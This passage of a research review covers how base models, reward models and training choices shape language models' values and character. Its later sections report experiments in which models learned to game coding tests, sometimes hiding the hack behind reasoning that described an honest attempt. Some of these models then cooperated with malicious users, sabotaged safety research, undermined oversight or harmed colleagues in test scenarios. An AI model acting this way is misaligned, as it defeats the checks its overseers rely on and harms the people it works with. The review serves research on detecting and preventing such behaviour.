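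"Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models. When a small Llama was paired with Gemma models of different sizes, the difference between the two words' scores was 0.89 with the smallest Gemma, 1.45 with a medium one and 1.94 with the largest. Larger models may be more certain of their top-scoring word, which would increase the difference even if the models' preferences were no further apart.

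The researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings, to isolate the effect of the base model. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart, then leveled off for the rest of the 9,578 steps. The Gemma-based model had come to score words such as "choice" higher, while the Llama-based model had come to score "families" higher.

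More data narrowed the gap further. In runs of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the gap largely closed at about 100,000, and the source of the data made little difference. Larger datasets also meant more training steps, but steps alone probably don't explain the result, because the gap stopped narrowing long before the end of the 77,000-comparison run.

Two other results make 100,000 comparisons look less like a general threshold. A Qwen-based reward model favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models didn't shrink during training on the 77,000 comparisons, and it was still there after 106,000. Another team trained Llama-based and Gemma-based models on more than 630,000 comparisons, and the gap between those models was also large. But that team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and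 may also preserve its values, so the result doesn't show that extra data stops narrowing the gap.

The evidence is limited to single words and mostly to one pair of values. The controlled runs used fixed seeds, so they don't show how much a new seed would have changed the gap. Still, the pattern is hard to attribute to chance, because it appears in models from several developers and in the base models.

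Choosing the reward model with the best benchmark score might not remove such differences. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that benchmark rank predicted accuracy on social questions with labeled answers, but not gender or occupational bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models are sensitive to the writing styles of particular model families, so a policy might earn extra reward just for writing like the model its reward model was built on.

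### More preference data and harder optimization

More preference data and harder optimization both count as pressure, but more data generally brings reward models' scores closer together, while harder optimization against any one reward model turns the remaining differences in scores into differences in behavior.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty makes this precise. Suppose two reward models disagree by d points about how far one response leads another. If two policies start from the same model and each reaches the optimum for one of the rewards, their odds of giving the first response over the second differ by a factor of

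e^(d/β)

With d at 0.2 and β at 0.1, the factor is 7.4. If more data halves d, the factor falls to 2.7. If the developer then lowers β to 0.01, it rises to about 22,000. The policies stay equally similar only if the disagreement d shrinks in proportion to the penalty β. Monteiro Paes and colleagues similarly prove that the loss from optimizing the wrong reward grows with the reward's error and with 1/β.

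In this example, as in the coloring task, each policy can become narrower while the two move apart. Here, however, the split comes from the reward models rather than from chance. They reward different behavior, so policies that follow them faithfully will end up in different places.

Actual policies also inherit tendencies from their own base models. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, tracked these tendencies during training. They used short stories in which someone asks for an opinion on, say, a cake that the speaker secretly rates at one star out of five. The model chooses among eight replies, such as calling the cake "amazing" or "not amazing". From many such choices, the researchers estimated the weights in a formula that psychologists had developed for human politeness:

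value of a reply = ω₁ · informativeness + ω₂ · kindness + ω₃ · impression made

The last term covers how honest or kind the speaker wants to seem, as distinct from how honest or kind the reply is.

They trained versions of Qwen and Llama on two preference datasets with two methods, PPO with a reward model and DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs. In all eight combinations, most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The dataset that emphasized following instructions and telling the truth raised the weight on informativeness, while the one that put more emphasis on harmlessness raised the weight on kindness. But throughout training, Qwen kept a higher weight on informativeness than Llama and a lower weight on the impression made. The preference data shifted both models without making their overall profiles converge, much as Christian and colleagues found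 for reward models.

The one exception was the balance a speaker wants to project, which the researchers estimated on a scale from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative). Under PPO, all four combinations of base model and dataset moved to about 0.7. Under DPO, Qwen went almost to 1 while Llama stayed lower. The PPO runs may have converged because they all used the same reward model, but the difference from DPO could also come from the training method itself. Each run made only one pass through its preference data, so the remaining differences might have narrowed with longer training.

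## Whether models from different developers are becoming alike

Different base models and reward models can lead to different behavior, but developers also train on much of the same public text and want the same correct answers. Whether their models are converging depends partly on what one compares: mistakes, open-ended answers, internal representations or values.

### Shared mistakes

Accurate models agree whenever both are right, so their overall rate of agreement is a poor measure of how alike they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement):

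κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the probability that two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. "Expected" is the same probability for two unrelated models with the same accuracies. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a and b, and each question has m options, then

expected = a·b + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (m − 1)

On four-option questions, two models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 65% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.42. Two models that are each right half the time would agree on only 33% by chance, so the same 80% agreement gives a κ of 0.70.

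Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models from a public leaderboard, using two large sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They divided the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both sets, and on one of them it rose in all 14 subjects. Most alternative measures they tried gave the same result, but one based on the distance between the models' probabilities showed no trend.

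*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. For 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how strongly this agreement was associated with accuracy and with shared origins. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. It was 5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Helm, the same difference in accuracy was associated with 13.5 points more agreement, and a shared developer with only 2.2.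 Some models may also have undisclosed connections. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link.

Shared errors can matter a lot when many organizations use different models for the same decision. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the 20% may have been rejected because they were a poor fit for the job, rather than because the models shared errors.

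Accurate models could also look alike because of mistakes in the test's answer key. Suppose 5% of four-option questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and two models make their real mistakes independently. If each model's real error rate is 40%, they would give the same answer on 37% of the questions marked wrong for both. If it is 10%, that figure would be 78%, because most of their shared "errors" would be correct answers. Neither measure can distinguish this from real convergence.

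CAPA has a related weakness, since it treats an unrelated model as equally likely to be right on every question. If half of a set of four-option questions are so easy that every model gets them right, two models that each independently get half of the rest right will still have a κ of 0.2. Goel and colleagues checked for this by grouping questions by difficulty. Similarity was about the same in each group and slightly higher for the hardest questions, so difficulty is probably not the main explanation. But that check averaged over all five accuracy bands, so it doesn't show how much of the trend would remain at a fixed difficulty.

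Wrong answer keys are not a problem for forecasting questions, because events settle the answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlations between pairs of models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, and they barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. According to earlier research that Spiro cites, the correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

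These correlations are less striking than they look, because both errors contain the same outcome. If two forecasters toss separate coins to decide whether to say 40% or 60% for events that happen half the time, their forecasts are unrelated, but the correlation between their errors is 0.96. The comparison with people is therefore fair only if the human figures come from the same calculation on similar questions. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

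### Open-ended answers

Different models can give similar responses even when a question has no correct answer to explain the similarity. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They converted each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests.

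Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Using responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one describing time as a river and another describing it as a thief. These answers still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. An average of 0.71 between two models is therefore weak evidence that they have the same ideas, though 0.82 is harder to dismiss. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the unrelated responses as only a reference for the scale.

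Some repetition remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs that Jiang and colleagues drew from single models with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Comparisons between models are more ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar responses to each request and found that they came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct style, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the 50 would come from about 22 models if it made no difference which model wrote a response.

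The best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described the responses as forming two clusters, one about rivers and one about weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors and found that rivers dominated, appearing in 90% of 2,150 responses from 43 of the original study's models, while weaving appeared in only 3%. In a newer group of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, rivers appeared in 81%. The prompts and types of model differed, so the drop doesn't show that newer models are more varied.

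People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models might be reproducing a common human choice. To find out, researchers would need to collect human answers to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this in a small pilot but suspected that most submissions came from language models.

The models can still produce less common ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for a metaphor that most language models wouldn't produce, or told the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly increase.

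### Internal representations

Some researchers have looked for convergence in networks' *representations*, the lists of numbers that a network computes for inputs such as photographs or sentences. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that as networks grow more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network handles images and another handles text.

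*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures exaggerate this trend. Some similarity scores are well above zero even for unrelated networks, and this baseline rises with the length of the representations. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which tends to give higher scores to networks with more layers. Both effects would make larger models seem more alike even if they weren't.

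Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs so that one network's representation of a photograph was no longer paired with the other network's representation of its caption. They then measured how far the real score exceeded the scores from many shuffles. The apparent convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared. Larger networks still had more nearest neighbors in common, but the distances between those neighbors were not more similar.

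*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the shared structure extends beyond near neighbors. The researchers connected all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two networks' trees shared. After the same correction, larger models shared more links. When the researchers also required the links' lengths to match, agreement fell, and stricter matching flattened the trend with model size. More capable networks therefore seem to relate the same items to each other, but not to the same degree.

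Models with similar representations can still behave differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models' representations had a similarity of 0.875 before the models reached a decision but only 0.274 afterwards. Even the higher figure may not reflect anything the models learned, because networks with random weights scored higher than trained ones. That figure also comes from a measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that a correlation between two networks doesn't establish that both represent the same underlying reality.

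### Values inferred from choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to infer models' values from their choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers put each pair in both orders and repeated the questions, then used the answers to estimate a *utility* for every outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ²:

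P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. If x's mean utility is 1 higher than y's and both utilities have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted this formula better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of the tested sets of three outcomes produced a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues also compared the models' lists of utilities and found that the lists were considerably more alike among more capable models, including models from different families.

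Greater consistency could itself explain some of this trend, because noise makes two sets of measurements look less alike. If two models' true utilities have a correlation of 0.8, but half of the variance in each model's measured utilities is noise, the measured correlation will be only 0.4. If 10% of the variance is noise, it will be 0.72. Larger models could therefore seem to converge even if their underlying preferences were no more alike than those of smaller models.

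Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question whether survey-style tests measure stable values. When they tested leading models' alignment with different cultures, the results varied with how they presented the questions. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues didn't predict its agreement on others, and prompts to adopt a culture's perspective had erratic effects.

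Khan and colleagues tested cultural surveys, but forced choices between outcomes could have the same problem. *Utility Engineering* partly addresses this by averaging over the order of the options and checking the utilities against open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time, which leaves many choices that the utilities didn't predict. Random instability can't explain why larger models look more alike, since it would make them look less alike. A shared reaction to the wording of the questions could explain the similarity, though, and averaging over the order of the options wouldn't remove that reaction.

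Larger models don't always have more similar values. Christian and colleagues found a gap between Llama's and Gemma's preferences for "freedom" and "love", and the gap was wider for larger Gemma models.

Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, asked 44 models to rate responses to realistic requests for advice and information. Human volunteers had rated how similar each response was to their own thoughts and had filled in a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, so the researchers could tell which responses appealed to people who held a given value. Most models had a similar profile, scoring high on benevolence, security and self-direction and low on power, achievement and tradition.

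Within a family, larger models' scores varied more across the ten values, while smaller models scored nearly the same on all of them. This describes the spread of scores within each model and doesn't compare one model with another. Suppose two small models each score 0.1 for benevolence and −0.1 for power, and two large models each score 1 and −1. The large models have much stronger priorities, but the two models in each pair have identical scores. Han and colleagues' result fits the finding that larger models have more definite preferences, and it is compatible with either convergence or divergence between developers.

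### Conflicts between values

Models that rank values similarly overall can still differ when two of those values conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, using more than 300,000 requests, each written to force a trade-off between two values. A *model specification*, which describes how a developer wants its models to behave, often doesn't settle such conflicts. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and other models scored each response from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favors it).

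At least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 requests. On more than 70,000, some models favored a value that others opposed. One request was about whether an internet company should charge less in low-income areas. Claude Opus 4 argued for lower prices on grounds of fairness, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

Some of the differences between models followed a pattern by developer. On the requests where the models disagreed most, Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models tended to favor efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok more often emphasized emotional connection. Other values, including business effectiveness and personal growth, varied between models without a clear pattern by developer. The models agreed on some limits, and all of them refused more often when a request involved a risk of child grooming.

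These totals exaggerate how often a typical pair of models would disagree. The researchers designed the requests to provoke conflict, and a request counts as divisive if any one of the 66 pairs among the twelve models disagrees. The list of values came from conversations with Claude, and most of the judges were Claude models. That could bias the scores, since Goel and colleagues found that models grading answers for correctness favor models that make similar mistakes. The study also covers only one set of models, so it can't show whether different developers' models are becoming less alike.

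The models disagreed most often where the instructions were unclear. On requests that divided the twelve models most, the five OpenAI models were 5 to 13 times as likely to all violate OpenAI's specification. Zhang and colleagues traced many of these cases to principles that contradicted each other or were open to interpretation. When a specification doesn't favor one answer, other influences on the model have more effect on which answer it gives, as they do when several correct answers earn the same reward.

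This also helps reconcile the stress tests with *Utility Engineering*. If two models' utilities follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9, the models will rank a random pair of outcomes differently about 14% of the time. When one model is almost indifferent between the two outcomes, they will disagree close to 50% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' requests probably included many such close calls, whereas many of the choices between Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes were easy.

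### Separating the causes

The search for a single correct answer can partly explain why models become alike in what they know and which mistakes they still make, but it can't explain why they use river metaphors more than others. Researchers could measure the effect of this search by having experts check the answers that accurate models agree on but that differ from the answer key.

The training that turns a base model into an assistant seems to affect how similar models are. In a preliminary test, Goel and colleagues compared a few models before and after *instruction tuning*, which is fine-tuning on requests and suitable responses. One was a Falcon model built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture. The table shows CAPA for each pair.

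| Models compared | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon transformer and Falcon Mamba | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Every pair was more alike after instruction tuning. Across the larger set of 130 models, similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the data from those of the method. Separating them would require fine-tuning the same base models with different methods on the same data, and with the same method on different data.

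Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may affect how similar models are less than training data and fine-tuning do. Their figures suggest it may matter more than they conclude, because after instruction tuning, the Falcon transformer was more than twice as similar to Llama and Mistral as the Falcon Mamba model was. But this comparison covers only one pair of Falcon models, which may have differed in more than architecture.

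Mazeika and colleagues favor shared pretraining data as the explanation for converging values, though they didn't vary the data to test it. Spiro offers some indirect support. Across five topics, human forecasters' average errors from before ChatGPT's release had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors, as one would expect if the models had absorbed human biases from text. But five topics are very few, and both sets of errors again depend on the same outcomes. A direct test would use one method to train some models on separate bodies of text and others on overlapping text, then compare them. Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiments came closest to this, and they found that the choice of pretraining data mattered far less than the individual run.

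Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output, could make models alike even if they share no source documents. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs from the same developer partly to avoid this, but a company can also train on text from another company's model, either deliberately or because such text is now common on the web. Jiang and colleagues mention this contamination as a possible cause of the similarity they found. Researchers could test for this effect by training some copies of a base model on responses from a single teacher and other copies on responses from different teachers, but none of these convergence studies did so.

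Isolating the effect of optimization is even harder. The more accurate models on a leaderboard are often also newer, larger and trained on more data, so a trend across them can't show how further training changes any particular group of models. To find that out, researchers would need to train base models from several developers on the same reward and compare them at successive checkpoints. Murthy and colleagues did a small-scale version of this with Qwen and Llama, and most of the differences between the two models persisted.

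Larger models tend to vary less from seed to seed, so larger models from different companies could look more alike on these measures even if the companies' recipes stayed as different as before. To rule this out, a study would have to compare the similarity between companies' models with the similarity between same-recipe runs with different seeds at each model size.

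## Experiments in which the same reward led to different character

Some researchers have kept the rewarded behavior roughly the same, changed one other thing about training, and tested how the models behave in situations the reward never covered. A model's *character* here means how it behaves in those situations, such as whether it deceives the people it works for.

Most of these experiments involve reward hacking, which in coding tasks usually means getting the tests to pass without solving the problem. A hack can be fairly harmless, but learning it may cause *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task leads to bad behavior in general. Betley and colleagues introduced the term in 2025, after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it became hostile and deceptive in unrelated conversations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein,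 2026) reproduced the effect with a much larger set of prompts.

### Permission to hack

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, found emergent misalignment after RL on coding environments from the company's production training. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Anthropic's model reportedly rarely found hacks on its own, so MacDiarmid's team described some to it, either in the prompt or in synthetic documents (invented articles and posts) that they added to its earlier training text. Models that learned to hack also cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research.

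Three countermeasures worked: preventing the hacks, adding varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*. An inoculation prompt tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to hack, but this affects its other behavior much less.

The checker scores only whether the tests pass, so an inoculated model and an ordinary reward hacker get the same score. The difference in their character must come from something other than the reward.

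However, inoculation also changes which policies can earn the reward. Suppose honest code can't pass the tests. A model that hacks only with permission then earns full reward if the prompt allows hacking and nothing if it doesn't. Inoculation therefore adds a fairly harmless policy to the Rashomon set. The reward function is the same either way, but without inoculation the model can earn the reward only by hacking without permission.

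In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests had been altered to be wrong, with five runs per condition. They scored each model on ten measures of misconduct in simulated conversations and workplace scenarios. The models that learned to hack did so almost 100% of the time by the end of training, and their misalignment rose as they learned. Models that never learned to hack showed no such rise. Inoculated models also hacked, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that never learned to hack.

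### The same RL from different starting points

Jose and Stastny also ran the same RL on models that had first been trained on different documents, which avoids the complication with prompts. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model came to speak well of hacking, even under hostile questioning, and judged its own hacks more favorably. If that belief had worked like an inoculation prompt, RL would not have changed the rest of the model's character.

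Instead, the models with this extra training became more misaligned than ordinary reward hackers. Their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. Part of the gap existed before RL, mainly on one scenario, but a gap remained when the researchers excluded that scenario. They suspect that the documents strengthened a link between hacking and bad conduct that the model had already learned in pretraining.

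Another set of documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Neither RL alone nor the documents alone meaningfully changed how often Llama gave consequentialist reasons in moral dilemmas, but together they raised it substantially. The hacks and the reward were the same with and without the documents, so the change in moral reasoning depended on what the model had read about hackers. This is cleaner evidence than inoculation provides that the prior shapes character, although it comes from one model and one environment.

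Running the RL for longer would probably have changed little, since GRPO barely updates a model whose attempts all pass. In the models trained on the pro-hacking documents, misalignment stayed flat after hacking reached nearly 100%. More training steps count as stronger optimization only while attempts still earn different rewards.

Ordinary RL on verifiable tasks may also leave a model's character mostly as earlier training shaped it. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracks 265 values through the training of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, using the value-conflict requests from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues' stress tests. The model's ranking of the values changed most during instruction tuning and DPO, and least during RL. Instruction tuning raised safety-related values, and DPO then lowered them. The ranking is a rough measure because it partly reflects how readily a model refuses requests.

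### Hacking without much misalignment

Other replications found that models learned to hack but often changed little otherwise. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a March 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models with 7 billion to 120 billion weights. They described the hacks in the prompt, in synthetic documents, or in both. Hacking was common, but misalignment was mostly low and varied between tests. The table shows the Olmo models for which they report two seeds with synthetic documents. The last two columns give the rates of misconduct in two workplace scenarios.

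| Model and source of hacks | Seed | Average over all tests | Undermining oversight | Harming a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents | 1 | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents | 2 | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents | 1 | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, documents | 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |
| Olmo 7B, documents and prompt | 1 | 10.1% | 2% | 44% |
| Olmo 7B, documents and prompt | 2 | 14.8% | 3% | 71% |

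With documents alone, the first seed of each model did more harm to colleagues, and the second undermined oversight more often. Most of this difference disappears in the averages. The runs learned the same hacks but developed different habits, though two seeds are too few to show how large such differences usually are.

The result also depended on the base model. When the researchers used both documents and prompts, misalignment rose in three of the four models and fell in GPT-OSS-120B, the largest. Training on the documents had already raised misalignment in two of the models before any RL. According to Golechha and colleagues, this did not happen in Anthropic's experiments.

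They also varied the KL penalty. A model trained with β = 0.02 more often hacked while its written reasoning described an honest attempt. They saw more misalignment with no penalty. They don't claim that the penalty caused these differences, because they compared so few runs. Among the runs they list as most misaligned, the 7B model averaged 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with it.

Their test of inoculation is even harder to interpret. They trained one model for each of six prompts, and models trained with inoculation prompts showed the highest misalignment in the two workplace scenarios, the opposite of Anthropic's result. A reply in the discussion of Golechha and colleagues' post concedes that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to say much. Jose and Stastny's five runs per condition are better evidence, though they used a different model and different tasks.

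Yudelson and Ivanov found even less misalignment. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, on a varied set of coding environments without telling either model about the hacks. Both learned to hack by exploring and then hacked more often in unfamiliar tasks, especially ones that resembled their training. GPT-OSS often wrote something like "let's cheat" before hacking. But neither model changed noticeably on broader tests of character. After training, Kimi sometimes misbehaved in one scenario, but it had done the same before training.

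Researchers also tried to produce misalignment by reversing inoculation. Partway through training, they added a prompt saying that hacking was unacceptable and a sign of a misaligned model. Hacking and reward dropped briefly, then recovered, but about 50 steps later the models' character still hadn't changed. The models had to disobey the prompt to earn the reward for a hack, so disobedience alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause broad misconduct. But the models may have learned to ignore the prompt, since their reasoning never mentioned it.

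It isn't clear why the results differ so much. Golechha and colleagues suspected that their models had memorized three simple hacks, and that more varied hacks would force a model to learn a general tendency to seek reward, which might bring more misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied hacks and got less misalignment. They suggest instead that varied hacks teach a model separate tricks, while a few repeated hacks teach it to see itself as a cheater. They say they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. It also fits poorly with Anthropic's findings, since Yudelson and Ivanov doubt that their environments were more varied than Anthropic's.

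The models themselves probably don't fully explain the result, because both GPT-OSS and Kimi became broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples. Synthetic documents might matter more, since those that discuss reward hacking as a single kind of behavior could lead a model to connect all its hacks with one type of character. Yudelson and Ivanov also say their RL may have been too weak, and that they may have tried too few seeds and settings.

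### Why the broad change can be easier to learn

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or about everything. Both solutions fit the training data equally well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo, Turner and Nanda showing that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. If so, training will tend to produce the general solution even though the data don't require it.

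Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that one would reach equally low training loss but behave better elsewhere. None did so convincingly. They compared the conduct of each run with that of runs whose loss was the same or higher. The largest advantage they found shrank steadily as they sampled more answers, as it would if most of it came from chance in the testing. Across most of their datasets, lower training loss went with more misalignment.

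Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a similar pattern in five models. They fine-tuned the models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and measured how often the same behavior appeared in others. The two rates followed

Φ⁻¹(rate in new subject) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in trained subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, α sets the height of the line, and β is its slope (not the strength of a KL penalty). Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so a developer who used these settings to reduce the spread of unsafe advice would also weaken the behavior in the trained subject.

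Restricting training to three layers changed the slope. For medical advice spreading to home repairs, it was 0.63 when only the earliest layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last ones were. If a rate of 50% in medicine goes with 21% in home repairs in both cases, then at 90% in medicine the first slope predicts about 50% in home repairs and the second about 37%. The choice of layers made little difference to flattery, which spread to new subjects almost completely either way. So models with the same trained behavior can differ in character depending on which layers are trained, but harder training in itself had no such effect.

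The broad change may be easy to learn because pretraining has already produced the internal features it uses. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that exists before any fine-tuning and is shared by four unrelated kinds of bad example. The paper reports that blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while adding them to the original model raised it as high as 45.4%. To learn the narrow rule, the model would presumably have to use these directions in one subject and suppress them in every other.

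More training can also change a model's character after it has mostly learned the task. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, with two seeds each, and tested them along the way. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 with both seeds. At that point it was not significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code, but it later became clearly misaligned. Models that became misaligned had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. A developer who tolerates a 7% loss in task performance could therefore choose between checkpoints with very different characters.

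That doesn't contradict the link between training loss and misalignment, because the loss can keep falling after the task score levels off. Some misalignment may also have begun earlier, at levels too low for the test to detect. The task and the misconduct were harder to separate in medical advice, which is closer in content to the questions used to test for misalignment.

The result sometimes varied with the seed. Only two of the 12 models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three more did with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the copies trained on insecure and secure code was 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 with the other. Only the second gap was statistically significant, but that alone isn't strong evidence that the seed changed the effect, since both gaps were in the same direction.

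Details of the data can also make results misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

### What a few runs can show

Even thorough tests of one model can't show how the next run would turn out, so Jose and Stastny reduced each run to a single score. Nine scores can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways. Only the actual division produces a difference as large as the one between the models trained on pro-hacking documents and the ordinary reward hackers, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008, the lowest possible with so few runs. While those tests concern the documents, the main evidence comparing inoculation with no inoculation is the gap between the group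 averages.

Mendi and Bent (2026) show in *Why2Speak* what can go wrong with a single run. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to decide when to speak up in a group conversation, then measured how much its decisions depended on its written reasoning. Cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of the original model's decisions, and replacing it with meaningless filler changed 40.3%. The 12.6-point gap indicates how much the content of the reasoning mattered.

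| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 |
| Correct decisions, with a bonus for relying on the reasoning | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 |

With the first reward, the bonus appeared to help enormously in the second seed and to do harm in the third. Each of the three seeds gave a statistically significant result when the researchers treated individual decisions as the unit, so running only one could have misled them. The averages differ by 5.6 points, about one standard error. Reliance on written reasoning is not the same as character, but there is no obvious reason to expect character to vary less.

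Large samples can establish the direction of an effect even when individual results vary widely. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) fine-tuned deliberately misaligned models to make their answers more consistent, for example by training them on their own most confident answers. Over 602 runs, the standard deviation of the effects was often larger than the average effect. In one of the paper's summaries, one method reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6, but reward hacking increased in about a fifth of runs. Flattery fell in only a quarter of 174 runs, which is very unlikely to be chance. This was supervised training, and the spread includes differences between base models as well as seeds, so it can't show how much RL runs with the same recipe would vary.

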